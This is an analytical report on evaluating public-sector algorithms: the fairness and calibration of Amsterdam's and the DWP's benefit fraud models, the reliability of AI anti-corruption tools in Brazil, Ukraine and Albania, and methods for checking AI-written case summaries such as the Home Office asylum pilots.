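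The model used 15 facts about each applicant, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postal codes. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets people see how each fact affects the score. An application that scored above 0.56 went to the enforcement department. There, one employee checked whether it deserved investigation and a second investigated it, according to *Researchworthiness*, the Municipality of Amsterdam's entry in the national algorithm register. A third employee, in another department, made the final decision.

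The training data came from 3,400 past investigations. The city admitted that its label, "investigation worthy", was open to subjective interpretation. More than half of the training cases had this label, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. This is the calibration problem described above. If exactly half of the training cases had been positive, 7% of real applications deserved investigation, and nothing else differed, a score of 0.56 would correspond to a real probability of about 9%. Under the cost formula, investigating at 9% treats a missed case as about ten times as bad as a needless investigation, which conflicts with the project's aim of sparing people needless investigations.

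The city consulted its data protection officer, a personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all of them approved. The Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, did not. It persuaded the city to drop some variables, including age, but in March 2022 it called for an end to the experiment. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

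### Which error to equalize

Amsterdam had to choose among several measures of fairness. Lighthouse Reports calculated four of them for the city's original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrong flags as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
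| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Flags on non-Dutch applicants were right more often, but non-Dutch applicants with nothing wrong in their applications were also far more likely to be flagged than Dutch applicants with nothing wrong in theirs. Both can be true because the base rates differ. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch applicants were labelled "investigation worthy". Both rates are so far above 7% that the cases are very unlikely to have been a representative sample of applicants. The labels may also have reflected caseworkers' prejudices.

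The city chose to equalize the third measure because it wanted each group to bear an equal share of the burden of wrongful investigation. This is a reasonable aim, but the third measure makes the gap look smaller than the fourth does, because it divides by everyone in the group, including those whose applications did merit investigation. Non-Dutch applicants are 29% worse off on the third measure and 70% worse off on the fourth.

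In May 2022 the city's analysts ran the model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Experts then re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. This was a good test on later data, but because the experts checked only flagged applications, it reveals more about false flags than about missed cases. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as likely as those with a Western one, and men 14% more likely than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few agencies do. The caseworkers wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than other nationals, and women more often than men.

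The developers corrected the model by changing how much each past case counted in training. Among applications that had merited investigation, they gave more weight to those from people with a Western nationality and less to those from people with a non-Western one. They did the reverse among applications that had not merited investigation. This weakened the link the model had learned between suspicion and facts that are more common among migrants. Afterwards the two groups had almost the same share of wrong flags, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

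The correction widened the gap in the share of flags that were wrong. It also widened the gap between parents and other applicants, which the city had not tested. A better model can sometimes narrow several gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports overstates the problem slightly when it writes that reducing bias on one definition will always increase it on another. But closing all the gaps is mathematically impossible while the base rates differ and the model still makes mistakes.

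### The live pilot

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. The pilot ran from April to July according to the register, and from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and it was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. It was also biased in the opposite direction from before. It was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones.

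Lighthouse Reports concluded that the threshold was too low, which the city could have fixed by raising it, but found the reversal of the bias harder to explain. The correction may have suited the earlier applicants but not those of 2023. Chance may also have contributed, depending on how many people were wrongly flagged. With 800 applicants of each sex, 80 wrongly flagged men and 98 wrongly flagged women would be compatible with no real difference between the sexes, but 240 men and 293 women would not.

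The comparison with caseworkers is also weaker than it looks. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model replaced their screening during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two directly. But according to the Pulitzer Center story, a human reviewed the same applications. These accounts could both be true if the reviewer was the employee who, according to the register, checks the model's label afterwards. Even then, a reviewer who has already seen the label doesn't provide an independent comparison.

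Rutger Groot Wassink, who was responsible for social affairs in the city government, ended the pilot in late November 2023. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, acknowledged that the city could not be sure the model did not discriminate, but he and others had wanted about another 12 months to improve it. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

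Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city, thought more time would not have helped. Before the pilot, he had warned that equal results for migrants as a whole could still hide unfairness to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postal codes. He is right that nobody can test every subgroup, because the groups soon become too small to measure, but the same limit applies to testing caseworkers' decisions. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that stopping it also meant choosing to return to a process with its own biases. The city promised a report on those biases but has postponed it several times.

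Amsterdam tested its system on later cases, measured errors by group and stopped when the results were bad. Its public reporting has been weaker. The system's register entry, last changed in September 2025, marks it as out of use but still describes it as fairer than the existing process and better than staff at selecting applications to investigate.

### The UK's model for benefit advances

New claimants of Universal Credit can ask for an advance to live on until their first payment. Since 2021 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a machine learning model to score these requests for fraud risk, and staff decide on the ones it refers. An internal DWP analysis found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The Public Law Project obtained the analysis under freedom of information rules, and Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’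 reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reported the findings. The department then published a fuller assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), covering April 2024 to March 2025.

The table below compares groups using two ratios. A referral ratio of 2 means that the model refers requests from that group twice as often as requests from the comparison group. The second ratio, a ratio of precisions, compares how often those referrals are correct, meaning that staff went on to refuse the advance.

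| Group | Compared with | Referral ratio | Correct-referral ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

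The figure of 49 for the oldest group may be unreliable because that group made up only 0.1% of the cases. The result for people aged 55 to 65 is more worrying. The model refers them nearly three times as often as people aged 35 to 44, and those referrals are correct only slightly more than half as often.

Precision is about the same for non-UK nationals as for UK nationals, but the model refers more requests from non-UK nationals, so it wrongly refers more of them. Suppose it refers 20 of every 1,000 requests from UK nationals and 30% of those referrals are correct, so 14 are wrong. By the department's ratios, it would refer about 45 of every 1,000 requests from non-UK nationals, and about 32 of those referrals would be wrong. Whatever the true rates are, non-UK nationals face wrong referrals more than twice as often.

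The department argues that fraudsters misrepresent their circumstances, so fraudulent requests may resemble legitimate ones from a particular group. If so, higher referral rates for that group could reflect a real difference in base rates, but honest members of the group still face the extra checks. IMA (2026), a body that monitors citizens' rights, reports that information from the department assured it that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. But other facts that correlate with nationality can produce the same gap, as they did in Amsterdam.

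The department treats a result as good when both ratios lie on the same side of 1. This is a weak test, because couples pass it even though the model refers them 0.83 times as often as single people and is right only 0.24 times as often. This suggests that the model refers too many couples.

DWP could test the model for fairness by age, but not by the other eight characteristics that British equality law protects, because too few of the people the model referred had answered the optional questions about them. Amnesty International told MPs that the department may have created systems that are "untestable for discrimination" (quoted in Trendall, 2026, *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*). At the least, nobody can infer from the published results that the model is fair by sex or race.

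Some of the design is good. Staff don't see the risk score or know that the model sent them the case, and the department mixes in requests that the model rated low-risk. The harm from a false referral is usually small, because requests that staff approve after a referral are paid a median of one day later. This justifies a low threshold for referral, but the median doesn't show how long the longest waits are, and even a short delay matters to someone with no money for food.

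It is harder to tell how well the model finds fraud, because the department says it is 2.9 times as effective as a random sample but does not publish its precision, the share of referred people who committed fraud. If 2% of sampled requests were fraudulent, the precision would be about 6%, and 94 of every 100 people referred would be innocent. If 20% were fraudulent, it would be 58%. The department also says the sample combines high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions", but if half the sample were high-risk, the high-risk fraud rate could be at most twice the sample's, not 2.9 times. The department must have weighted the results or meant something else by the phrase.

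The department's most senior civil servant, Schofield (2025), told MPs in a letter, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, that the model has directly saved less than £5 million in three years by identifying about 7,000 requests that staff then refused. He credits the department's controls as a whole with preventing much more, but writes that the department has no formal programme of random checks to measure how many requests are fraudulent. The estimated loss for 2024–25 ranges from nothing to £60 million. Trendall asked whether the savings exceeded the cost of the model, and the department did not clarify.

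The department promised to retrain the model to reduce the disparities by age and nationality, so the 2025 ratios may not describe the version now in use. *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), which MPs published in September, concerns a newer assessment of the model's effectiveness. To judge whether retraining worked, outsiders need each group's precision and false positive rate before and after it, as well as the ratios between groups, because a ratio can move closer to 1 whether the model improves for one group or gets worse for the other.

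## How far can an AI warning of corruption be relied on?

AI tools can search far more contracts and accounts than auditors could read, but an agency that receives a warning of corruption often has no quick way to check whether it is right. Corruption, the abuse of public power for private gain, is hard to establish. When a contractor bribes an official to win a contract, both profit, so neither complains, and their paperwork may be in order. A doubtful benefit claim is easier to check, because the benefit office can ask for payslips or bank statements, which often settle the matter.

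### How the tools work

The simplest tools apply fixed rules. For example, a system might give a tender one point if only one firm bid, one if bidding was open for less than a week and one if the winning price was within 1% of the official estimate, then send every tender with at least two points to an auditor. Armenia's corruption prevention commission applies rules to officials' asset declarations, according to *Harnessing artificial intelligence (AI) for anti-corruption*, a review from U4, an anti-corruption research centre in Norway. The software compares each declaration with the official's earlier ones and with other state databases, and a mismatch triggers a full analysis of the official's assets.

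Other tools learn from records of past audits, convictions or sanctions. They identify which features of a budget, a contract or a person tended to accompany corruption.

Some tools look for patterns among bidders. Firms that agree in advance who will win still submit losing bids, which can look different from honest ones. U4 describes a study by Huber and Imhof, who turned firms' bids into images and trained an image-recognition model on Japanese and Swiss markets with known cartels. The model classified about 19 in 20 firms correctly. Network tools map the links between people and companies. Brazil's revenue service built one, ContÁgil, which draws on ownership registers, asset declarations and tax payments. Investigators used it in Operation Car Wash, one of the country's largest corruption cases, to connect shell companies with politicians and businessmen.

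Other tools analyse text. Katona and Fazekas, whose work U4 also reviews, studied about 119,000 Hungarian contracts and found that adding the wording of the tender raised a model's accuracy at predicting single-bid tenders from 77% to 82%. A single bid is only a warning sign, so the model may not predict corruption itself. A large language model can also quote the suspicious clause, such as a requirement that the supplier have an office within two kilometres of the town hall. An auditor can check a quoted clause in a minute, but would find it much harder to notice a document that the software never returned. In February 2025 Britain's Serious Fraud Office found that searches in its document-review software had omitted files because of their formatting.

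### Why the warnings are hard to verify

Conviction records include only the people the authorities caught. *Unfairness in AI Anti‑Corruption Tools* (Odilla, 2024) describes MARA, a model that a Brazilian official developed in 2014–15 to score federal civil servants for their risk of corruption. It learned from past dismissals for corruption. Agencies with strong internal oversight catch more of their own staff, so MARA may focus on them and miss corruption in those with weaker oversight. This is another example of the selective labels problem. *Predicting politicians' misconduct* used disciplinary prosecutions of Colombian mayors as its label, and U4 points out that decisions to prosecute are not random and can be political. If prosecutors mostly pursue the opposition, a model trained on their cases will learn to flag opposition mayors.

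Even a thorough investigation may not settle whether a warning was right. Suppose auditors investigate 100 flagged contracts and prove corruption in 20. The tool's precision is then at least 20%. If the auditors can prove only half of the corruption in those contracts, the true figure is 40%, but they can't tell from their files how much they missed. Some favours are also legal, as when a minister writes a rule to suit a donor, and a model trained on proven offences has no examples of these.

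Officials can adapt to monitoring. If they learn that single bids attract auditors, they can have a friendly firm put in a second bid that is sure to lose. U4 warns that an official who knows the red flags could even sell the list. Transparency International Ukraine tried to avoid this problem when it built DOZORRO, a system that monitors Ukrainian tenders. Instead of using a fixed list of flags, it asked twenty experts to judge whether each of about 3,500 tenders looked risky, without seeing the amounts or the buyers' names, and trained the model on their answers. This makes the system harder to game, but the model learned only which tenders experts found suspicious, not which were actually corrupt.

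Zinnbauer (2025) argues in *Artificial intelligence in anti-corruption* that AI lets agencies adjust their red flags as fraudsters change tactics. That is true in principle, but a model needs recent proven cases to learn the new tactics, and corruption cases can take years to prove.

### Brazil's audit lottery

Brazil has better corruption labels than most countries because it chose which municipalities to audit at random. In 2003 the federal government began selecting them with the national lottery machinery, excluding those with more than 500,000 people, according to *Measuring Corruption from Text Data* (2025). A team from the Comptroller General's office (CGU) visits each selected municipality, inspects its use of federal money and publishes a report.

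Ash, Galletta and Giommoni (2021), in *A Machine Learning Approach to Analyze and Support Anti-Corruption Policy*, used 797 items from municipal budgets, such as spending on agriculture, property taxes and cash in hand, to predict the audit results of 1,481 municipalities audited between 2003 and 2009. They used a gradient-boosted classifier, which builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the ones before. They divided the data into five parts and tested each part with a model trained on the other four.

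The model was right about 72% of the time, compared with 58% for a rule that classified every municipality as clean and 56% for logistic regression, a standard statistical method. The model's AUC (area under the curve) was 0.777, which means it gives a randomly chosen corrupt municipality a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one about 78% of the time. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

Ash and colleagues then simulated targeting audits by score. The CGU audited about 203 of the country's 5,563 municipalities a year, chosen at random, and found corruption in 46.6% of them. (This is higher than the 42% in the training data because the simulation counts each audit once, not each budget year.) If the CGU had instead audited the 203 with the highest scores, it would have found corruption in 85.6%, which is 84% more corrupt municipalities for the same number of audits. With targeting, 111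 audits would have found as many as the 203 random ones, a reduction of 45%. The 84% and 45% come from the working paper. In the version that an economics journal published in 2025, Ash and colleagues similarly report that targeting could detect "almost twice as many" corrupt municipalities.

Even with this gain, most corrupt mayors would not have been audited in a given year. Their chance of an audit would have risen from 3.7% to 6.7%.

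The true gain is probably smaller. The main test assigned each year of a municipality's data separately to training or testing, so a model could train on a town's 2005 budget and be tested on its 2006 budget, with the same audit result attached to both. It could then score well partly by recognizing the town. In the journal's online appendix, Ash and colleagues report a stricter test that puts all of a town's data in either the training set or the test set. Accuracy falls to 62.5% and the AUC to 0.631. The working paper had called the results of such a test "comparable" and the policy gains statistically identical, which is hard to reconcile with so large a drop.

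The simulation may have a similar weakness. Each of the five models was trained on four-fifths of the audit data and then scored every municipality. If the simulation used all five scores, as the working paper's description suggests, most of the scores for an audited municipality came from models trained on its result. An agency that wants to copy the method should first test it on data from later years, for municipalities the model was not trained on. Ash and colleagues advise some scepticism about their exact numbers, since algorithms have often changed decisions less than their designers expected.

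The lottery also doesn't determine what counts as corrupt. The main label covers severe irregularities such as illegal procurement, fraud, favouritism and over-invoicing, and applies to 42% of municipalities. A broader label, which includes signs of mere mismanagement, applies to 76%. An alternative label uses another team's reading of the audit reports, which gives the share of inspections with irregularities in each municipality. Ash and colleagues labelled the top quarter corrupt, so the resulting figure of 24% reflects their cutoff, not how common corruption is in Brazil. Scores from the models trained on the 42% and 24% labels have a correlation of only 0.51, so many towns would rank high on one audit list and much lower on the other.

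### Keeping the audits neutral and unpredictable

Unlike a lottery, a model may treat parties differently. Without any adjustment, using the Brazilian model would have meant auditing towns run by PTB and DEM more often and those run by PMDB, whose corruption it underestimated, less often. Ash and colleagues kept the model's scores but ranked towns separately within each of the five largest parties, so that the same share of each party's towns would be audited. These audits would find corruption in 83.6% of cases, compared with 85.6% without the adjustment, which is still 79% more than random audits find.

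So neutrality between parties has very little downside here, but it doesn't give every mayor the same risk of an audit. Suppose 60% of one party's towns are corrupt and 30% of another's, and that audits of both parties are equally precise. A corrupt mayor in the cleaner party is then twice as likely to be audited, because that party's audit quota is spread over fewer corrupt mayors.

Once mayors know that their accounts determine who gets audited, they can change the accounts. Ash and colleagues found that predicted corruption fell after audits that had uncovered corruption, but they could not rule out that officials had switched to methods the model does not detect. They recommend keeping some random audits alongside the targeted ones, because random audits can catch mayors who fool the model and provide new data for training it.

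### When corruption is rare

A model that works on Brazilian municipalities may work badly on individual contracts or officials, because corruption may be far rarer among them. For example, a tool might catch 72% of corrupt cases and wrongly flag 28% of clean ones. About 65% of its flags would be correct if 42% of cases were corrupt, but only about 2.5% if 1% were.

The Brazilian budget model makes a different mix of errors. With the cut-off at a score of 50%, it catches 56% of corrupt cases and wrongly flags 16% of clean ones.

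Odilla reports that MARA, one of the CGU's tools, has 83% accuracy, 81% precision and 85% sensitivity. If these figures come from the same test, they are consistent only if about half of the people tested were corrupt. With 487 corrupt officials among 1,000, for example, the model would catch 414, miss 73 and wrongly flag 97 of the other 513. The figures for a related tool, Risk Classification for Public Contracts, also imply that about half of the test cases were positive. Hardly anyone believes that half of a civil service is corrupt, so neither precision figure shows how often the tool's warnings would be correct in normal use.

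| Tool | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Precision if 42% are corrupt | Precision if 1% are corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative tool | 72% | 28% | 65% | 2.5% |
| Budget model | 56% | 16% | 72% | 3.4% |
| MARA | 85% | 19% | 76% | 4.3% |
| Risk Classification for Public Contracts | 96% | 25% | 74% | 3.7% |

If 1% of cases were corrupt, more than 95% of the cases flagged by each of these tools would be clean. The tools would still be of some use, since a flagged case would be between two and a half and four times as likely to be corrupt as a case picked at random. Some tools may not work in other countries. A model trained on Brazilian budget categories has no obvious application in a country with different accounts, and Ash and colleagues leave open whether theirs would work abroad.

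### What tools in use have achieved

The best-known working example is Alice, a Brazilian system that reads tender notices and contracts daily and compares them with databases of sanctions and company ownership. It emails auditors about risks before the government awards the contract. The CGU built Alice, and the Federal Court of Accounts later added machine learning. According to U4, Alice helped to suspend or cancel tenders worth more than R$9.7 billion (about US$1.75 billion) between 2019 and 2022.

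That large sum is the value of the tenders that officials stopped, not the amount that corruption would have cost. Officials may stop a tender because of a drafting error and reissue it a month later. The total also doesn't show how many alerts were wrong or how many of these tenders auditors would have stopped anyway. Auditors complained that they received more emails than they could check, so some correct warnings may not have been followed up. If a tool sends 100 alerts a day to a team that can read 20, raising the alert threshold or ranking the alerts well would help more than making the tool more sensitive.

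Evidence for other tools has similar gaps. Rosie, a Brazilian civic project, checks expense claims by members of congress and posts suspicious ones on the social network X. Claims for meals fell by about 10% after its launch, though other changes may have contributed. In Peru, an AI system that screens reports of suspicious transactions doubled the number of cases that investigators could refer to prosecutors. This is encouraging, but a referral does not establish wrongdoing. DOZORRO's team analysed 165 Ukrainian procurement procedures in July 2025 and found violations in 89, most often inflated prices. That share would be more informative if the team had also examined a random sample of tenders that the system had rated as safe.

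Laranjômetro, a model from 2020, looked for women whom Brazilian parties had registered as candidates only to meet a gender quota or obtain campaign money. Its developers passed suspicious candidacies to journalists and prosecutors, and some led to penalties after the authorities proved them illegal. Odilla reports an accuracy of 58%, compared with 15% for a random classifier. The 15% is probably a precision figure, since random guesses between two answers should be right about half the time.

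Many Chinese counties and cities have stopped using Zero Trust, a system that analysed data on officials' performance and assets. The reported reasons were false positives and doubts about whether it could detect some kinds of corruption. Zinnbauer notes that several early anti-corruption tools closed or stayed small, for reasons such as poor data and lack of money.

### Who gets flagged

Odilla worries that tools trained on past enforcement will repeat its biases. She cites tests by Lima and Andrade, who obtained models and data from three Brazilian agencies that assess corruption risk in procurement. The models gave higher risk scores to new companies, particularly those whose owners received or had received Bolsa Família, a cash benefit for poor families.

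The pattern has a plausible explanation, because a corrupt contractor may register a company in the name of a poor person who knows nothing about it. An auditor therefore has reason to look into an owner who is on benefits and has a large government contract. But someone who used to receive the benefit and has started a real cleaning business gets the same score. An auditor can tell the two cases apart by finding out who controls the company's bank account, which is a far better test than whether the owner has been poor.

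Odilla interviewed 12 people in Brazilian law enforcement who had developed anti-corruption tools or knew about their creation, and spoke informally with five more. She found that developers had not considered the risk of unfairness or looked for technical ways to reduce it. Developers in her earlier research were unworried because the tools only support human decisions. This is a weak defence, because the flags influence what auditors examine, and the audits' findings may be used to train the next model. MARA also used political affiliation as a predictor, which gives a governing party an obvious way to misuse it.

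Odilla had information about early versions of the three tools she studied but, like other outsiders, could not inspect their code. Her work therefore identifies where unfairness could enter but doesn't measure how much there is now. The agencies could measure it by comparing false positive rates for different groups of owners.

### From a warning to a sanction

The main argument for AI screening is its low cost. Once an agency has the data, scoring another thousand contracts costs almost nothing. Zinnbauer mentions one project that compiled 17 million tenders from across the European Union, more than any team of auditors could read. But legal scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells argues in *New paper on procurement corruption and AI* that such tools repeat what human officials already do, so they can bring only incremental improvements. He adds that procurement data are poor and would be difficult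 to improve, and that due process limits what an agency may do with the results even when a human stays involved.

Both positions fit the Brazilian results. Finding 84% more corrupt towns, or even half that, would be a real improvement, but people would still do all the auditing. The CGU sends 10 to 15 auditors to each municipality for a couple of weeks, which adds up to roughly 120 working days. If 3% of a tool's flags were correct, the agency would spend about 4,000 working days on each corrupt town it found.

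An agency can avoid many full audits of clean contracts by checking flagged contracts in stages. Suppose a tool flags 1,000 contracts, of which 30 are corrupt, and an official spends half a day on each file. If the official keeps 24 of the 30 corrupt contracts and clears 873 of the 970 clean ones, 121 remain, and about 20% of those are corrupt. A full audit is much easier to justify at that rate. The first stage still takes 500 days and misses six corrupt contracts.

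A red flag can justify reading the file, asking for documents or starting an audit. Brazil audits towns without any suspicion, so even a weak flag is a good reason to audit one town before another. A flag can also justify a short pause before the government signs a contract, as long as someone uses the pause to investigate.

An AI warning of corruption cannot justify excluding a firm from public contracts, fining it or dismissing an official. Even on the working paper's favourable figures, about 29 of the 203 highest-scoring Brazilian towns would be clean, and nobody could tell which from the scores. A firm facing exclusion needs an allegation it can answer, which a score does not provide. If an audit prompted by the warning shows that two rival bids came from the same computer, the agency can put that fact to the firm. The sanction should rest on such evidence, and would then be equally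 sound whatever had prompted the audit.

Publishing a warning can also punish the person it names. Rosie has flagged 8,276 transactions involving 735 members of Brazil's congress. It posts them for citizens and legislators to confirm or refute, so a member's name may become public before anyone has checked the claim. U4 advises having a person verify warnings before they are published because false positives can ruin reputations.

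### Albania's Diella

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would join his cabinet as minister for public procurement, and promised tenders free of corruption. Diella had been a virtual assistant on the government's public services website. The government did not explain how Diella would assess tenders. Without knowing the criteria, data and error rate, nobody outside the government could judge whether the assessments would be credible.

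By late 2026 the official plan sounded more modest. Rama presented a centralized public purchasing system in November, and the government's Media and Information Agency reported in *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar* that technology would support every step but people would still make the decisions. According to the headline of Abc News' *Revolucion digjital në prokurimet publike, Rama* (2026), he announced the end of bureaucracy, with everything passing through Diella. Both accounts can be true, but if everything passes through Diella, it could strongly influence which bids officials take seriously. Rama also announced a second virtual assistant, Gjoni, according to 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*.

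It is unclear when AI will first be used in tenders. In October 2026, Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* reported that the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, expected AI to be used in procurement starting that autumn. Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj* gives her target as autumn of the following year.

The agency that created Diella has come under investigation over rigged tenders and cooperation with a criminal group, as the news site 24 Orë reported, citing the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists. Diella's own development was not among the suspect tenders, and an investigation is not a finding of guilt. But the case shows why an AI system cannot be assumed to be incorruptible, since the people who choose its criteria, maintain its code and supply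 its data can take bribes. U4 warns of "algorithmic capture", in which someone manipulates a procurement system once and well-connected firms benefit for years.

Albania could test Diella by running it on past tenders that independent auditors have examined, including some picked at random, and publishing its errors. The auditors should not answer to the agency that built Diella.

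## How can a written summary or draft ruling be checked?

An agency can't test a two-page interview summary by comparing it with a single recorded result, as it could a score or a flag. The summary may contain forty claims about the case, some true and some false, and its worst fault may be an omission. Language models also write false sentences as fluently as true ones, so readers can't identify errors from the style.

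### What goes wrong

The best-known error is the invented fact. According to The Law Platform's *UK judge questions Home Office's alleged AI use after fake evidence cited*, the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, refused a Moroccan woman's asylum claim by relying on an official country note dated July 2021 that seems never to have existed. AI is suspected, but not proven, to have produced the reference. In another case, a senior crown prosecutor cited a precedent that did not exist. The Guardian understood that it came from an AI answer to an internet search, according to guestposter's 2026 blog post, *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?*.

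People can also cite sources that do not exist. In November 2026 Canada's Federal Court sent back a decision to strip a man of refugee status because the adjudicator had quoted a nonexistent ruling (Mach, 2026, *Adjudicator relied on 'phantom' citation to remove refugee status*). The man's lawyer blamed carelessness and did not think AI was involved. Someone has to look up the sources whether a person or an AI wrote the text.

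Other errors are harder to spot. A summary can omit the fact that decides the case. A draft ruling can cite a real law that doesn't apply, or apply the right law to the wrong dates. The system may also have failed to process part of the file, such as a scanned attachment with no machine-readable text.

### Tracing each claim to its source

To check what a text does contain, a reviewer splits it into the smallest statements that can be true or false on their own, then looks for the passage that supports each one. Suppose a summary of an invented asylum interview includes this sentence: "The applicant, a teacher, said that police detained him twice in 2021 and that his brother lives safely in the capital." The sentence makes five claims:

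| Claim | What the transcript contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| He is a teacher | Answer 12: he teaches mathematics | Supported |
| Police detained him twice | Answers 31 and 48 describe two arrests | Supported |
| Both arrests were in 2021 | Answer 48 dates the second to January 2022 | Contradicted |
| His brother lives in the capital | Answer 60 confirms this | Supported |
| His brother is safe there | Nothing about his safety | Unsupported |

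The wrong date could seriously harm the man's case. If his written statement correctly puts the second arrest in January 2022, a caseworker who relies on the summary may conclude that he has changed his story.

Legal claims take more steps to check. The reviewer must establish whether the cited authority exists, contains the quoted words, supports the point and applied at the time, and whether the facts meet its conditions. The reviewer can settle the first question in a minute with a database search, but the last needs someone who knows the law. Even a citation that passes all these checks doesn't show that the model reached its result for the stated reason.

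Reviewers should also grade errors by how much they matter. In the Canadian case, the judge, Angus Grant, said that a forgotten citation to a valid authority would have been inconsequential, and that an accurate paraphrase without a citation would not have worried him much. The invented quotation mattered because it answered the pivotal question, whether criminal harassment was a "serious" crime under the Refugee Convention.

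An agency should count errors per document as well as per claim, because a tool that gets 98% of claims right could still make an error in a large share of documents. If each summary contains 40 claims and errors are independent, only about 45% of summaries (0.98⁴⁰) are free of errors. The actual share is probably higher, because errors cluster in difficult files.

At one minute per claim, checking a summary with 40 claims takes 40 minutes, which may be more time than the summary saves. Most agencies could check only a sample of summaries this way. Checking is much faster when the summary links each statement to a numbered answer.

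### Looking for what is missing

Tracing the claims in a text cannot reveal what the text leaves out. Suppose the invented applicant also said that police beat him during the second arrest and made him promise to stop attending opposition meetings. A summary could omit this and still pass a check of every sentence.

To find omissions, the reviewer has to work from the file to the summary. Someone who knows the legal test reads the whole file before seeing the summary, lists the facts that could affect the result, and then checks which of them the summary includes. If it includes only eight of 12 listed facts, it has missed a third, even if everything it says is correct. This check measures something like sensitivity, whereas tracing the summary's claims back to the file measures something like precision.

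The reader has to make the list before reading the summary. Someone who starts with the summary tends to look for the things it mentions and can easily miss a fact that it leaves out.

Agencies can also test the system by planting a fact in an old file. For example, a tester adds a hospital letter on page 212 that would change the outcome, then checks whether the summary mentions it. Repeating this with each type of document, including scans, tables and handwritten notes, shows which types the system fails to read.

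### Judging the case without seeing the answer

A draft ruling also proposes a result, and experts can disagree about the right one. In a fair test, two officials decide the same past cases without seeing the AI's rulings or each other's decisions. If they see the AI's ruling first, they may agree with it only because it influenced them.

Suppose two referees decide 100 old appeals this way and agree on 88. The AI's score could then differ by up to 12 percentage points depending on which referee's answers the agency counts as correct. A third expert should settle the 12 disputed cases, or the agency should report them separately.

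The referees' 88% agreement is less impressive than it sounds because some of it would occur by chance. If each referee upholds the original decision in 80% of appeals, they would agree on 68% by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). They achieved 20 of the 32 percentage points available above chance, or about 63%, a measure called Cohen's kappa. A tool that always proposed upholding the decision would likewise match each referee 80% of the time, whatever the files contained.

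The reviewers should then check a mix of AI drafts and officials' drafts without knowing which are which. Otherwise the agency learns how many errors the tool makes, but not whether it makes more than officials do.

### Running the same file again

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same file can produce different texts on different days. The variation is harmful only when it changes the result. Testers run each file several times with the same settings to find out how often the result changes. They can also change details that should not matter, such as the order of the attachments.

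Ten runs can miss an inconsistency. If the tool gives a different ruling on a file one time in ten on average, there is a 65% chance that ten runs will include at least one different ruling (1 − 0.9¹⁰). An appeal whose result changes between runs should go to an official without a recommendation, because the runs give the agency little reason to prefer either answer. Consistent results can still be wrong. A system that uses an outdated earnings limit, for example, may make the same mistake in every run.

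### The Home Office asylum pilots

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes pilots of two AI tools in asylum casework between May and December 2024. Asylum Case Summarisation condenses interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. Asylum Policy Search finds and summarizes official information about applicants' countries.

In the summary pilot, caseworkers logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it. Those who had the tool saved an average of 23 minutes, or 32%, on transcript review, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. In the search pilot, caseworkers logged 270 cases with the tool and 214 without, and the tool saved 37 minutes per case. The caseworkers reported their own figures, and the department chose units that were available rather than representative ones.

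The evaluation also concluded that the summary tool had not affected the quality of decisions, because quality reviewers upheld a similar share of decisions in both groups. However, technical specialists read every summary before it could reach a caseworker and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or had missing information. Those cases went ahead without a summary, so the finding cannot show what happens when a caseworker receives an inaccurate or incomplete one.

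It is also weak evidence about the summaries that remained. The reviewers checked only a sample of decisions, and the evaluation does not give the sample's size. Even if they had checked all 334 decisions in one group and all 95 in the other, and upheld 90% in each, the true rates could have differed by about seven percentage points.

The evaluation reports that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries. Only 26 of the 60 caseworkers in the first phase answered the survey, so this figure appears to represent six people. If those who replied were typical, the 95% confidence interval would be about 11% to 42%. The department left out the second phase's survey because only six people replied.

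Just 42% of respondents thought the summaries gave them the right amount of information. They did not show where in the transcript each statement came from, because the designers had left out references to keep the pilot technically simple. This made the summaries harder to check, and some caseworkers said that was why they saved little time.

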